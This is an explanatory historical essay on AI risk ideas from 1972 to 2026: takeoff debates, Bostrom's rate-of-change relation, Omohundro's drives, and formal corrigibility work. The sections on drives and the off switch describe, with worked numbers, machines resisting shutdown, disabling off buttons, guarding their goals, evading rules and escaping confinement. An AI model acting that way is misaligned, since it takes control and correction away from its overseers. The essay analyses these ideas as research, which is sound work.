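In 1972 there was good evidence that AI would advance through hand-written knowledge. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, was one of the field's few clear successes. By Michie's figures, the chemical formula of one ether allowed 11,428,365 structures. DENDRAL's stored rules about mass spectrometry, a method of weighing fragments of molecules, cut these to 22,366, and another kind of measurement left a single candidate. Even Lighthill praised DENDRAL, and concluded that programs succeeded when their designers put in a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem.

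However, DENDRAL could only do chemistry. Michie considered inductive generalization, the ability to draw general rules from particular cases, central to intelligence, and said it was the ability researchers understood least. McCarthy's own uncertainty also counts against the premise, because researchers could not be very confident about which approach would solve the fundamental problems if they had not yet identified them. Engineers eventually built the most capable general systems by training neural networks, without first understanding how those networks would work inside.

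The safety premise is more plausible for goals than for behavior. A hand-written theorem prover will not have a goal of gaining power unless someone programs that goal in. But fast search can make even a readable program's behavior hard to predict, as it did with the chess computer Deep Blue. The programmer of a typical chess program of the early 1970s could read all of its roughly 12,000 instructions and still have to run it to find out its next move.

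Rules can also be readable without showing when they no longer hold. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik pointed out in *Expert Systems* (1986) that programs like MYCIN, the medical adviser, concentrate on a single task and often do not indicate the limits of their knowledge. A doctor could agree with every rule MYCIN used and still get a bad answer about a patient whose illness the rules did not cover.

Readable programs are not always easy to correct, either. A chess player can learn about a new kind of checkmate from a short explanation. McCarthy complained in 1974 that teaching the same thing to a program usually required understanding the program in detail and changing it in several places, as if brain surgeons educated people by reconnecting their nerve cells. Matters had not improved much by the 1990s. *Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996) lists ways ordinary programs remained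 opaque: users generally could not ask a program the purpose of its actions, failures were hard to track down, and users could not see what programs communicated to one another. The last problem is the most important for Michie's city, where engineers might understand every program separately but not the whole network.

The Serbelloni group seems to have known that people couldn't always predict a system's behavior by reading its code. It listed the risk that people could lose control by failing to understand complex systems, and it proposed programs that understand other programs as a remedy.

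McCarthy was right that the self-improving systems of 1972 were harmless, but he did not suggest how anyone would notice when that changed or what precautions builders of such systems should take. The letter therefore gives a reason for at least early monitoring of the approach he thought dangerous. He preferred the other approach, but a rival laboratory or government could still try this one, and the group expected fierce international competition.

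The claim that knowledge would arrive in time depends on the approach. If people have to understand intelligence before they can build it, they can use that knowledge to make policy before the machine exists. But a system that improves itself in ways nobody understands could arrive before the knowledge does. Even on McCarthy's preferred route, the time for making policy might be short, because he thought a machine equal to a person would become far more intelligent with the next generation of computers. People would then have only a few years to learn from a machine that was not yet much more intelligent than they were. They couldn't rely on the machine's advice either, unless they already knew it was safe to trust.

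McCarthy did have a good reason to fear acting too soon. In *The Real Computer Revolution* (McCarthy, 1980), a symposium talk, he again declined to discuss the social effects of human-level AI, saying he did not know enough to say anything sensible. He deplored the "what if" conferences that Michie and others held. If somebody asked presidential candidates for their positions on AI, he said, they would first say "huh?" and then have an underling write something that suited the party, and the result might be a new law, "stupefying in its silliness". Rules drafted in 1972 would probably have been about programs like DENDRAL, and would have been of little use for neural networks. McCarthy's argument is a good one against detailed regulation, but a much weaker one against studying the dangers or paying somebody to watch for them, as Michie wanted.

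### What other researchers expected

Michie also gave participants at Serbelloni a questionnaire on the first and last days and, according to Powell, later sent the same one to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. The questions covered how many years would pass before machines had "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", whether human intellectual and cultural life would improve, decay or stay the same, and the "risk of an ultimate 'take-over'" by intelligent machines.

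About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents still expected AI to improve intellectual life. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that their timing estimates were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

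Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, calculated the poll's median answer as 50 years, which meant 2022. Surveys taken decades later typically gave 30 to 40 years, so the poll is evidence against the idea that early AI researchers always thought success was close. But the questionnaire apparently offered only five answers, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years would have had to choose between 20 and 50.

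Michie did not explain in his article how he chose the 67 people, what "takeover" meant, or how many of them answered the takeover question. Grace counts 63 answers on timing. AI Impacts could not tell from the article whether Michie had run the poll himself, but the questionnaire Powell found in the archives suggests he did. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) reported what seem to be the same results in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, and a later database of AI predictions apparently listed them as a second survey.

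The poll is too poorly documented to show what the whole field believed, but it does show that a good number of researchers took the possibility of a takeover seriously in 1972. Dismissal of the danger therefore cannot fully explain why the field waited. A person who thought the risk substantial but 50 years away might reasonably have left it to the next generation. McCarthy allowed that human-level AI might be only five years away, so his case for waiting depended instead on how people would build it.

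### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s. In 1976 he attacked the AI community in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. McCarthy took him to be arguing that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it would not learn about the world as a human being does.

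Weizenbaum's main claim was that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as psychotherapy, however well computers might perform them. McCarthy saw no objection if a machine cured the patient. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that therapy by machine would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. It might not have this effect on everybody. But if he was right, better programs, readable rules and waiting would not help, because the harm came from the decision to use a machine at all. Michie, who had given the Serbelloni group an earlier paper by Weizenbaum, dismissed the book's argument as "demagogy".

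### The harms that arrived

Powell argues that many of the group's predictions came true through methods it had not considered. Courts use algorithms to predict who will commit another crime, companies and countries compete fiercely over AI, and researchers work on ways to explain the behavior of incomprehensible programs. She connects this with the shift from symbolic AI to neural networks, but that is only a partial explanation, since some of the risk scores courts use are simple points systems that can be added up by hand.

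The group's list of risks held up better than McCarthy's reasons for waiting. A government can misuse a powerful system whether it uses logic or a neural network, and rivals will compete over either. But McCarthy's reassurance applied only to machines that people built by first understanding intelligence.

The psychologist Richard Gregory, whose paper on intelligent machines Michie presented at Serbelloni, had warned that important effects can have completely unnoticed origins. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led people to build poor housing in hard-to-drain valleys, where residents fell ill. Anyone asked about the dangers of the buses would have thought of traffic accidents rather than disease.

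## Self-improvement and the expected jump in capability

In his 1972 letter, McCarthy set aside machines that improve themselves in ways nobody understands, because the existing ones were too primitive to do harm. Twenty years later, such machines had become the main worry. Between 1993 and 2014, several influential writers argued that AI would not stay at human level for long and might far surpass it within weeks or even hours. Good had made the core argument in the 1960s. The later writers tried to work out how fast the change would be and whether a single project could keep the gains to itself.

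### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He used it to mean the point at which something more intelligent than people drives technological progress, so that old models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

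Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, which is AI in the ordinary sense. A large network of computers and their users might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge expected any of these to lead to runaway progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out actions in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that did this even faster would speed up all invention, including the invention of better minds.

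He also expected hardware to get ahead of software. Writing the software would involve many false starts, so by the time it worked, computers would probably be substantially more powerful than brains. The first successful program would then have more computing power than it needed, and it might surprise even researchers who thought they were only adjusting a few parameters. But Vinge also described a case in which there would be no runaway. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If so, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

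Vinge did not think people could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a prisoner's year of planning takes about half a minute of the jailers' time. He also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it less capable than rivals without them, and competition would favor the rivals. Enhancing people seemed easier to him than building AI, but he was not convinced it was safer. He thought humans had inherited a deadly attitude to competition, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign.

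### Seed AI

Vinge did not specify a design. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) proposed one in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*: seed AI, "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement." He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI, in 2000, and at that time he wanted to build such a machine. Burden quotes his "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI to surpass people has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

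In Yudkowsky's plan, programmers first build a primitive but complete mind out of many specialized parts. The machine starts by improving small pieces of itself, for which the programmers can supply a clear measure of performance. As it gets better at understanding complicated systems, it can take on larger pieces, until it is redesigning the whole. He stressed that self-improvement brings no benefit until the machine has some intelligence to apply, so the builders have to solve much of the problem of general intelligence themselves.

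He had several reasons to think the process would go far once it started. People read code by slow abstract reasoning, but an AI could have a sense for it, as people have for shapes and sounds. It could also observe how it forms memories and concepts, which people cannot do, and it could add hardware. Evolution had also left a lot of room for improvement, because it cannot make several coordinated changes at once. For example, the genetic code uses 64 codons to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution cannot reassign the spare codons because almost every existing gene would break.

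Yudkowsky did not expect this machine to be conventional symbolic AI. He thought that networks of word-like symbols were "poisonous" to AI research, and he was equally dismissive of neural networks, which he thought resembled a brain only at the level of an earthworm's. But seed AI assumes that the important parts of a mind are in code that its programmers, and later the machine itself, can understand and rewrite. Neural networks fit this assumption badly. The program that trains one can be quite short, and most of what the network has learned is in millions or billions of numbers, so an AI might be able to read all of its own code and still not understand how it thinks.

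### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the matter on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts along with a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", or "foom". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" to mean that the increase would happen inside one AI, which would end up far more intelligent than anything else in the world.

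Hanson compared this with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding and dispersed in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

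Yudkowsky answered that no human group had ever rewritten the circuits it thinks with. He compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which produces exponential growth, whereas the total received by an investor who spends the interest each year grows linearly. Human brains had stayed roughly constant and had still produced roughly exponential progress in technology. If a mind's work also improved the mind itself, he expected either much faster growth or almost none. His example of the second outcome was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then stopped improving. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

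His evidence came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and natural selection took a few million years to produce it from something like a chimpanzee's. So, at least up to the human level, better minds had not become drastically harder to find.

Hanson did not accept the mathematics or the evidence. He wrote that real economies contain dozens of loops in which one thing speeds up another, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He argued that a model can produce infinite growth if it includes just two factors and leaves out diminishing returns. He also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that his scenario required less than Hanson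 supposed. It needed some years of ordinary work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before the AI had advanced nanotechnology.

Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. The history of the brain suggests that better designs exist, but it gives little idea of how quickly an engineer or an AI would find the next one.

### Cyc and the value of knowing a lot

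For Hanson, the "real sticking point" was whether growth would be local. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that people can add or exchange. If AI improves mainly through content, developers can buy and share it, so the whole industry advances. Growth could be local if a few architectural insights matter most, because the project that finds them can leave everyone else behind.

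Yudkowsky thought sharing would be hard. If two AIs see an apple and each builds its own concepts around it, he argued, their thoughts are in different languages even if they run the same program. The AI projects of 2008 did not have similar programs. Hanson thought they varied so much because the field was immature. He wrote that nearly every new technology starts out in a wide range of styles and then converges on a standard design, which makes sharing much easier.

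The test case was Cyc, a database of common sense that Lenat began in the 1980s. After Eurisko, he had concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, so he had people enter facts into Cyc by hand in a logical language. The plan was to do this until the system knew enough to read and learn by itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and thought that anyone who admired Eurisko, as Yudkowsky did, should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. He admitted that Cyc still had only a small part of common sense, and doubted that a system that only asked and answered questions could be very dangerous.

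Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would keep only a little mathematics, because the connection between its symbol for Paris and the city existed only in its programmers' minds. Hanson objected that random strings would ruin a person's conversation too. They would, but the person could still do things that don't depend on words, such as finding the way home.

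### Hanson's emulations

Hanson thought whole brain emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI than after it. He expected dozens of groups to try to build one once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would probably be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. It would then need a few key insights and many small ones to make its emulation cheaper than a human worker. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. Hanson expected that the world economy would eventually double in a week to a month instead of about 16 years, without any single project owning it.

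Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, pointed out in a comment that emulation could also concentrate power. A government could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, all starting with the same aims. Hanson said this sounded like a "crazy paranoid" rant, and that copies would quarrel as even twins do. Shulman's scenario requires only a machine that its owner can copy, not one that redesigns itself, and today's AI systems are also easy to copy.

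### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the dispute in a single relation. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff was likely.

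Three simple cases show how much depends on the two quantities. Let I be the level of intelligence, starting at 1, and let the constant be 0.5 per year.

- If effort and recalcitrance are both constant, dI/dt = 0.5, so I = 1 + 0.5t.
- If the machine supplies the effort in proportion to its own level, dI/dt = 0.5 × I, so I = e^(0.5t).
- If, in addition, recalcitrance falls in proportion as the level rises, dI/dt = 0.5 × I², so I = 1/(1 − 0.5t).

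| Years | Constant growth | Growth with the level | Growth with the square of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | No finite value |

A real machine would run into physical limits before reaching infinity, so the last column means only that growth becomes explosive within a fixed time. As a fourth case, we could just as easily assume that the machine supplies the effort as before, but recalcitrance rises with the square of the level. Then dI/dt = 0.5/I, and the level after two years is only about 1.7. The relation is therefore compatible with any kind of takeoff. To choose between them, we would need to know how recalcitrance changes, and there isn't even an agreed unit for I.

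According to the guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom had reasons to expect low recalcitrance: a human-level AI might gain a great deal by reading the internet very quickly, its owners could buy more hardware, and one last missing insight might make everything else work. A commenter on the guide asked why developers would have waited until then to use the first two. Language model developers used both earlier, pretraining models on much of the internet and spending heavily on hardware while the models were still far below human level. One last missing insight remains possible, but the commenter doubted that large projects often work that way.

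Bostrom also described a "crossover", the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work. A very useful tool can still be far from crossover. The guide gives the example of Google making its search 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their time searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

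### What depended on the jump

It is hard to see how one project could take over the world without a sudden local jump in capability. If progress takes years, rivals can copy methods, hire away staff or buy the same machines, and governments can step in. When Yudkowsky conceded that a takeoff might last two years, Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but had precedents.

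The expected jump also supported the claim that people would get no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a machine that went from harmless to unstoppable in a week would produce no intermediate failures to learn from. This is why Yudkowsky rejected trusting "to luck and later correction" and wanted builders to be able to guarantee an AI's goals before it improved itself. Hanson replied that most people would see a plan to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war, however kind the AI's intended values.

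Some of the danger remains even without the expected jump in capability. Yudkowsky argued that even if thousands of AIs advanced together, they could share improvements with one another but hardly at all with biological humans, who would become like a country where nobody can invest. Hanson expected people to keep their property, because AIs would need the same legal institutions to keep the peace among themselves. That dispute is more about law and power than takeoff speed. A weaker form of the argument about failures can also hold without the jump. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid progress would leave no time for slow trial and error, because human institutions work much more slowly. This argument requires only that AI moves faster than governments do, whether or not one project dominates.

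### Language models and the 2008 forecasts

Language models improved mainly as companies trained larger ones on more data, which took huge numbers of chips and a lot of money. Engineers also found better methods, but no small project produced a model that rewrote itself into a superintelligence. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models that were among the most capable.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom whose predictions were better*, a retrospective written about 15 years after the debate, gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. Hanson had said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which is a fair description of AlexNet. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by noting that a trained language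 model can run on a laptop, but such models are much weaker than the largest ones, and someone still has to train them.

Hanson was also right that designs would converge. Most leading systems now use some version of the transformer, so an improvement to one often helps the others. It is less clear whether systems can share what they have learned. The retrospective counts such sharing in Hanson's favor, because engineers can attach a language model to an image model and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Commenters replied that averaging generally requires networks with a common starting point, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Developers do train models on the output of other models, which passes on some knowledge, but less directly than in the market for content that Hanson described.

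Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right that emulations would not come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, so Hanson's position is less relevant than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike ability in only one field, such as biology research, because the skills required would also let it learn many other jobs. Language models support this view, since the same model can write code, translate and answer questions about medicine.

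Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right about content. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, though pretraining works roughly that way. He was right that AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which pretraining provides, but wrong to think that people might have to enter it by hand. Yudkowsky correctly put learning ahead of stored facts, but he thought researchers would first need to understand intelligence. He answered "emphatically not" when someone asked whether he was using neural networks for his AI.

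### AI research done by AI

Self-improvement in 2026 looks different from seed AI. A model helps people make the next model by writing code, running experiments and monitoring training runs, rather than by editing itself.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has found that time horizons grow exponentially, and the best models' was about an hour in March 2025. A model with a longer time horizon can do more of a research project without help.

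OpenAI and Anthropic likewise report that AI is speeding up their own research. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power is rising and machines supply more and more of it. The effect on speed could stay modest for some time and then become very large. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is 1.33 times at 25 percent, twice at 50 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Real research would speed up less, because experiments also have to wait for chips. Still, steady automation could lead to a sharp acceleration in this way, without the deep insights that Yudkowsky expected.

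None of this evidence measures recalcitrance. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, laboratories may need all this extra effort just to maintain the current rate of progress.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on institutions than on capability. Hanson had likewise expected regulators and customers to slow the sale of emulations. The argument is strong for hospitals, courts and schools but weaker for an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to reorganize. Capability could therefore rise very fast in a few laboratories while most of the economy changes slowly, and outsiders would have little direct experience of the most important systems.

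In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that it would count against his view if programmers smoothly pushed an AI up to average human ability while it was still not good enough at redesigning minds to improve itself. He thought this unlikely but possible, and it is close to what happened with language models. He ruled out the possibility that programmers would then push the AI well past human level and it would still improve smoothly, with no intelligence explosion. Models now do only part of a laboratory's research, so that prediction is still open.

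## Machines that maximize a goal

A sudden jump in capability would be dangerous only if the machine used its new abilities harmfully. Theorists who expected a jump therefore had to predict the aims of a machine that nobody had designed yet. In the 2000s most of them modeled it as an expected-utility maximizer, a concept economists had developed to describe rational choice. They used this model to argue that nearly any goal, however innocent, would give a capable machine reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

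### The formula and its appeal

The average score by which such a machine chooses an action a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

The sum runs over every possible state s of the world. Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, the probability it gives to that state, and U(s, a) measures how desirable it finds the result of doing a in that state. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, so its average value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Utilities replace pounds because decisions depend on more than money.

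The model is very general, since U can stand for chess victories, profit or world peace. It also separates beliefs from goals, so a theorist can change only the goal and work out what follows. AI researchers were also already familiar with the model. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, presented AI as the design of rational agents, and Burden describes AI risk writers' turn to decision theory as part of the same trend.

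Economists call this agent *Homo economicus*. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro found the name ironic because the model describes humans rather badly, and he expected it to describe AI much better.

### What coherence arguments prove

Omohundro had to explain why a machine made of neural networks or theorem provers would end up behaving like an ideal economic agent. He asked his audience to imagine someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro had once seen a bird with a similar problem. It attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month.

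Evolution would correct the bird's behavior only if shiny bumpers were common enough to affect which birds had offspring. Omohundro argued that a machine that could rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses in advance and remove them, whatever its original design. This is a coherence argument: an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing, so a capable agent will make its preferences consistent.

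The mathematics behind it is a theorem about an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance of C is too high.
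- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

The theorem proves that an agent that meets its conditions acts as if it had credences and a utility function and maximized expected utility. Nobody has proved that advanced AI will meet the conditions, and Bales argues that the usual reasons for expecting it are too weak. Violating continuity, one of the conditions, may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. For example, an agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some disaster and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a billion.

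Successful organizations also put up with incoherent preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because few people can exploit such cycles. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly conceded that incoherent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker.

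Another difficulty is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Nobody can therefore predict what an AI will do from the claim that it will maximize expected utility, unless they also assume something about what its utility function is likely to contain. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences look circular, but it could value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three, in which case it has maximized its utility perfectly.

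Bales still thinks the argument supports the weaker claim that developers and competition will push AI somewhat closer to the ideal, especially where others could take advantage of it. That seems right. But the risk arguments depended on a machine that consistently pursues a goal in the outside world over a long period, and coherence alone does not produce one.

### Omohundro's drives

The rest of the argument follows quite easily from assuming a machine of that kind. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) described tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI would have "unless explicitly counteracted." Omohundro's favorite example was a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it will win, and which expects to win 10,000 more.

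- If somebody switches it off, it wins no more games. An action that lowers the chance of this by one percentage point is worth 100 wins.
- If its programmers give it the goal of playing checkers instead, it also wins no more chess games. By its present standard this is as bad as destruction, even though the robot would go on working perfectly well.
- If it can improve its own program enough to win 10 percent more often, it gains 1,000 wins.
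- More computers and energy would let it play more games and play them better.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that a chess-playing robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" even if nobody gave it a survival instinct or any ill will. He did not think programmers could prevent this by forbidding the machine to change its own code, since it would treat the rule as a problem to solve and might build a second machine to do the forbidden work. He hoped instead to prevent it by choosing the right utility function at the start.

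Omohundro told his audience he did not care whether the system used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But his argument still relies on the self-rewriting machine that Yudkowsky also had in mind. The machine has to study its own workings, write down its goals explicitly and then guard them. When Omohundro described how such a machine might learn chess, he imagined programmers supplying the rules and the aim in formal logic. A trained network's goals, if it has any, are not written down anywhere that the network could find and protect them. But self-preservation, the first item on the list, requires much less of a machine than the others do. Any machine whose plan requires it to keep running has some reason to do so.

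### Intelligence without good intentions

Bostrom gave the theory its best-known form. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition, the argument for the orthogonality thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, so improving the search does not favor one goal over another.

Some people expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly without the faculty needed to understand them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals. They think such a machine would probably not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in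 *Artificial Intelligence*, answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflection leading them to abandon their goals.

The thesis is only about what is possible. To argue that such machines would be dangerous, Bostrom also needed a reason to expect bad goals. He thought it would probably be technically easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one whose goal is human welfare. That is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, but much less obvious for a system that learns from human writing.

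Instrumental convergence is the other half of the argument. Bostrom's list of widely useful means was close to Omohundro's: survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His most famous illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. As Burden recounts it, the machine turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and prevents people from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. A modest target might not help, because, as Bostrom pointed out, a machine told to make just 32 could use any spare resources to check repeatedly that it had really made them, since each check makes success very slightly more certain. This depends on the machine having nothing better to do. If each check carried even a small penalty, the machine would stop once the benefit of another check was smaller than the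 penalty.

Bostrom attached several conditions that retellings often leave out. For example, an agent may change its own goals to make a credible promise. It may also not find it worthwhile to collect resources if it lacks easy ways to do so or faces rivals as strong as itself. The argument that an agent would expand without limit applies to a superintelligence without serious competitors, so it depends on the kind of takeoff that Hanson disputed.

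### The off switch

If a maximizer has reason to resist shutdown, its designers might be able to choose a utility function that removes the reason. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined guarding an AI with explosives and a person ready to detonate them. The AI could respond by seizing control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

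In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the problem in a small formal model. The agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. They wanted a utility function under which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, has no reason to prevent or provoke a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

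A numerical example shows why this is hard. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 from finishing the task and s from being switched off. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will press it. Disabling the button lowers its utility by 0.02.

- Leave the button alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × s = 0.9 + 0.1s
- Disable it: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

Disabling the button is better when 0.98 is greater than 0.9 + 0.1s, or when s is below 0.8. If s is above 1, the agent gains from being switched off and may try to make that happen. If it can't reach the button, it could do something alarming so that the programmers press it.

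If shutdown is worth between 0.8 and 1, the agent has no reason to prevent or cause it, so a programmer might choose 0.9. But the safe range can change. If the chance of a press is p and preventing it lowers the agent's payoff by c, the agent resists whenever the value of shutdown, s, is below 1 − c/p. A more capable agent will probably find a way to disable the button that lowers its payoff less, and if c falls to 0.001, the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.99. The value of the task can change too. If luck makes finishing worth 2, the agent has a reason to avoid a shutdown worth 0.9, and if the task's expected value falls to 0.5, it has a reason to seek one.

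Soares and colleagues examined a variation on Armstrong's remedy that automatically adjusts the value of shutdown to equal what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The agent then has no incentive to change the chance of a press, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. For example, an agent writing software for construction machinery would not make the machines obey the button if doing so took even a little extra effort.

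The agent also gets a strange incentive to manage the news. Suppose it will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected value without a press would be 10, and the adjustment would make a shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

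Soares and colleagues also rejected the obvious fix of penalizing an agent for deceiving people, because an agent with a reason to deceive would search for methods that the definition of deception had missed. They compared this fix to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They found no utility function that met all their requirements, and suggested that a solution might mean "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely."

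### Agent foundations

MIRI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, called this kind of research agent foundations. Nobody knew how people would build a superintelligence, but if every sufficiently capable design approached the same ideal, researchers could study that ideal with pencil and paper long before such a machine existed.

Much of the work concerned problems where the textbook model fails. An ideal agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine can, so MIRI looked for sensible ways to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Another problem was how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't predict everything the successor will do, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs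 therefore has trouble justifying trust even in a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

MIRI's choice of model also reflected an expectation about which machines would matter. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an earlier paper from the institute, set aside the reinforcement learning agents of its day on the grounds that such an agent might seize control of its own reward, and might never become superintelligent because it had no model of itself and so could not protect or improve its hardware. The paper focused on a future design with a utility function over states of the world.

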